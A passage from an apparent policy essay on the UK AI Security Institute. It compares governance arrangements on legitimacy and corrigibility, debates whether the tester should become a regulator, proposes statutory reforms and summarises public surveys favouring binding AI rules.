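Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, has tried to judge AISI by the same standards as other ways of governing AI. In the paper, Rost takes six requirements from political theory and asks one question about each. Legitimacy, for example, requires public reasons that people could reasonably accept. Corrigibility means someone outside has enough authority to correct or stop an AI system. Non-domination means the people affected can effectively challenge decisions, and subsidiarity means decisions are made at the right level of government.

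Rost rated each arrangement "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". The table shows the ratings for AISI and three of the other five cases.

| Requirement | AISI | EU AI Act | US medical device regulation | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Failing | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
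| Non-domination | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

AISI did relatively well on accountability because it publishes reports, gives away its testing software and answers to parliamentary committees. It failed on corrigibility because it cannot require a developer to change a model or block a release. The EU AI Act got the same rating for legitimacy as AISI, although an elected parliament had passed it. Rost thought the Act's classification of risks was hard to justify to the people affected and that unelected standards bodies had too much influence over the details. If that is right, legislation alone does not guarantee legitimacy.

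Rost both designed the framework and assigned the ratings, and calls for other analysts to repeat the exercise. Some results are debatable. For example, developers' voluntary commitments scored higher on corrigibility than AISI because developers can correct their own models, but the question was whether an outside body could do so. Rost concedes that "failing" would also be a reasonable rating for the commitments.

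The accountability rating also combines AISI's accountability to the public with the accountability of developers. AISI's publications help the public hold it to account, but they do not require developers to answer to anyone. An institute can be open about its own work and still be unable to act on what it finds. The ratings are therefore more useful for identifying AISI's weaknesses than for ranking it against the other arrangements.

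### Whether the tester should become the regulator

The Tony Blair Institute published its paper in September 2024, when the new Labour government was planning an AI bill. It wanted a statute to make AISI an independent technical body, free from day-to-day political control but without regulatory powers. AISI would develop tests and standards, help other organisations assess developers, and publicly report whether companies were complying with the rules. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement. If a gap remained, ministers could temporarily impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse.

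One argument for this separation is that developers trust AISI with unfinished models and discuss problems frankly because it cannot punish them. If the same staff could issue fines, company lawyers would join the conversations and engineers would volunteer less. A scientific body can also revise its conclusions more easily than one that has staked its reputation on approving a product. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, although they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Their companies have an interest in being tested by a body that cannot fine them.

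Advocates of combining the roles think a trusted institute without powers achieves too little. ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that would license the developers of the most powerful models. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted both AISI and sector regulators to be able to block unsafe products, because it thought testing mattered only if somebody could refuse approval. The Bloomberg columnist similarly argues that a government tester offers a clearer route from test results to enforcement, and asks why anyone would monitor a dangerous technology without being able to stop it.

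Practical arguments also support this side. Few people can evaluate advanced models, and two public bodies would compete to hire them. A separate regulator might also misunderstand a technical finding or take too long to act on it. Losing some of developers' goodwill would matter less to AISI if the law compelled them to provide access. American medical device regulators combine review with the power to recall products, and Rost rated them "strong" on both accountability and corrigibility.

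American aviation offers a compromise. The column cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model, but the FAA does not investigate major accidents alone. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no power to regulate, investigates them and makes recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must formally respond within 90 days. The government can reject a recommendation, but it must publicly explain why.

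A similar arrangement would suit AISI better than becoming a regulator. It would preserve most of the candour that the Tony Blair Institute values, and it would stop a serious finding from reaching a department and going no further. It would still need a regulator to act on the findings, and existing British regulators have no clear authority over a model before somebody puts it to use. The Tony Blair Institute doubted in 2024 that Britain urgently needed a new regulator, partly because it judged that the models of the time posed limited security risks. AISI's cyber results in 2026 have weakened that reason, but not the case for keeping the tester separate from the regulator.

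Others have come to favour separate bodies. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Commons business committee has since recommended a regulator separate from AISI.

Hatheway suggests a different way to protect independence, through a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding. These institutes would be harder for a government or company to silence. But they would face the same obstacle as AISI when they asked to see an unreleased model, and they would have less diplomatic influence.

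### Changes short of regulatory power

Britain could improve AISI's mandate without deciding who should regulate AI. The simplest step would be to put the institute on a statutory footing. In its response to the Commons science committee, the government said it would do this to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

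The Tony Blair Institute recommends the National Data Guardian as a model. This official advises the English health and care system on confidential patient information and cannot fine anyone. The role began without a statute in 2014, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2018. Public bodies in health and care must now take account of the guardian's formal guidance. The Tony Blair Institute also cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because this government advisory body was less effective for never becoming independent as planned.

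A statute could set out AISI's remit and require ministers to get Parliament's approval before changing it. If such a statute had existed in 2025, ministers could still have moved the institute towards security, but they would have had to defend their decision to drop bias from its remit in a parliamentary debate. The remit would need to be broad enough for AISI to respond to a new danger without waiting for an amendment.

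Reporting duties would help with dependence. AISI could name developers that refuse access, as the Commons science committee proposed in 2024, and could tell a parliamentary committee in confidence what it had left out of its public reports and why. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians, already examines secret material. Confidential reporting would protect trade secrets and dangerous details while letting someone outside the government check for self-censorship.

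Parliament could also have a role in choosing AISI's leaders. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official forecasts for the British economy, is a useful precedent. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint its chair, because the public would have little trust in the forecasts if it thought ministers had picked a friendly forecaster. AISI's assessments are open to the same suspicion, particularly when a government wants to attract investment from the companies whose models AISI tests.

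These changes would answer much of the objection about democratic authority and some of the worry about capture, though none of them would force a developer to hand over a model. They would also cost little compared with a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that a safety regulator usually costs more than £100 million a year, 50% more than AISI's current budget, and suggested that levies on industry might have to fund it.

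### What the public wants

Four surveys published in 2025 suggest that most people want binding rules, which makes the legitimacy of voluntary testing harder to defend. KPMG, a consultancy, and the University of Melbourne ran the largest, which Hatheway cites. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly surveyed people in Britain, as did the pollster YouGov for ControlAI, and Gallup surveyed Americans.

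| Survey | Sample | Question in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Are you wary of trusting AI? | 54% wary |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | Same | Does AI need regulation? | 70% yes |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK residents | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
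| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | Same | Is it important that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | 88% yes |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | Should the law make developers prove that their systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
| Gallup | About 3,000 US adults | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or reduce them to speed it up? | 80% keep, 9% reduce |

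The British figures come from organisations that favour more regulation, and most of the questions mention a benefit without a drawback. Almost anyone would want a company to prove that its product is safe if that had no drawbacks. Gallup's question is more demanding because it mentions slower development, which four in five Americans were still willing to accept.

None of these questions asked people to choose between a statute and voluntary testing by a government institute. Many respondents may never have heard of AISI or CAISI, and some might have accepted voluntary testing if told what it had achieved. The surveys also predate the AI cyberattacks of 2026, which may have changed opinions. Still, they make it hard to argue that Britain has held back from legislation because the public wanted it to. AISI lacks the power to stop a harmful product, which 88% of respondents thought it important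 for someone to have.
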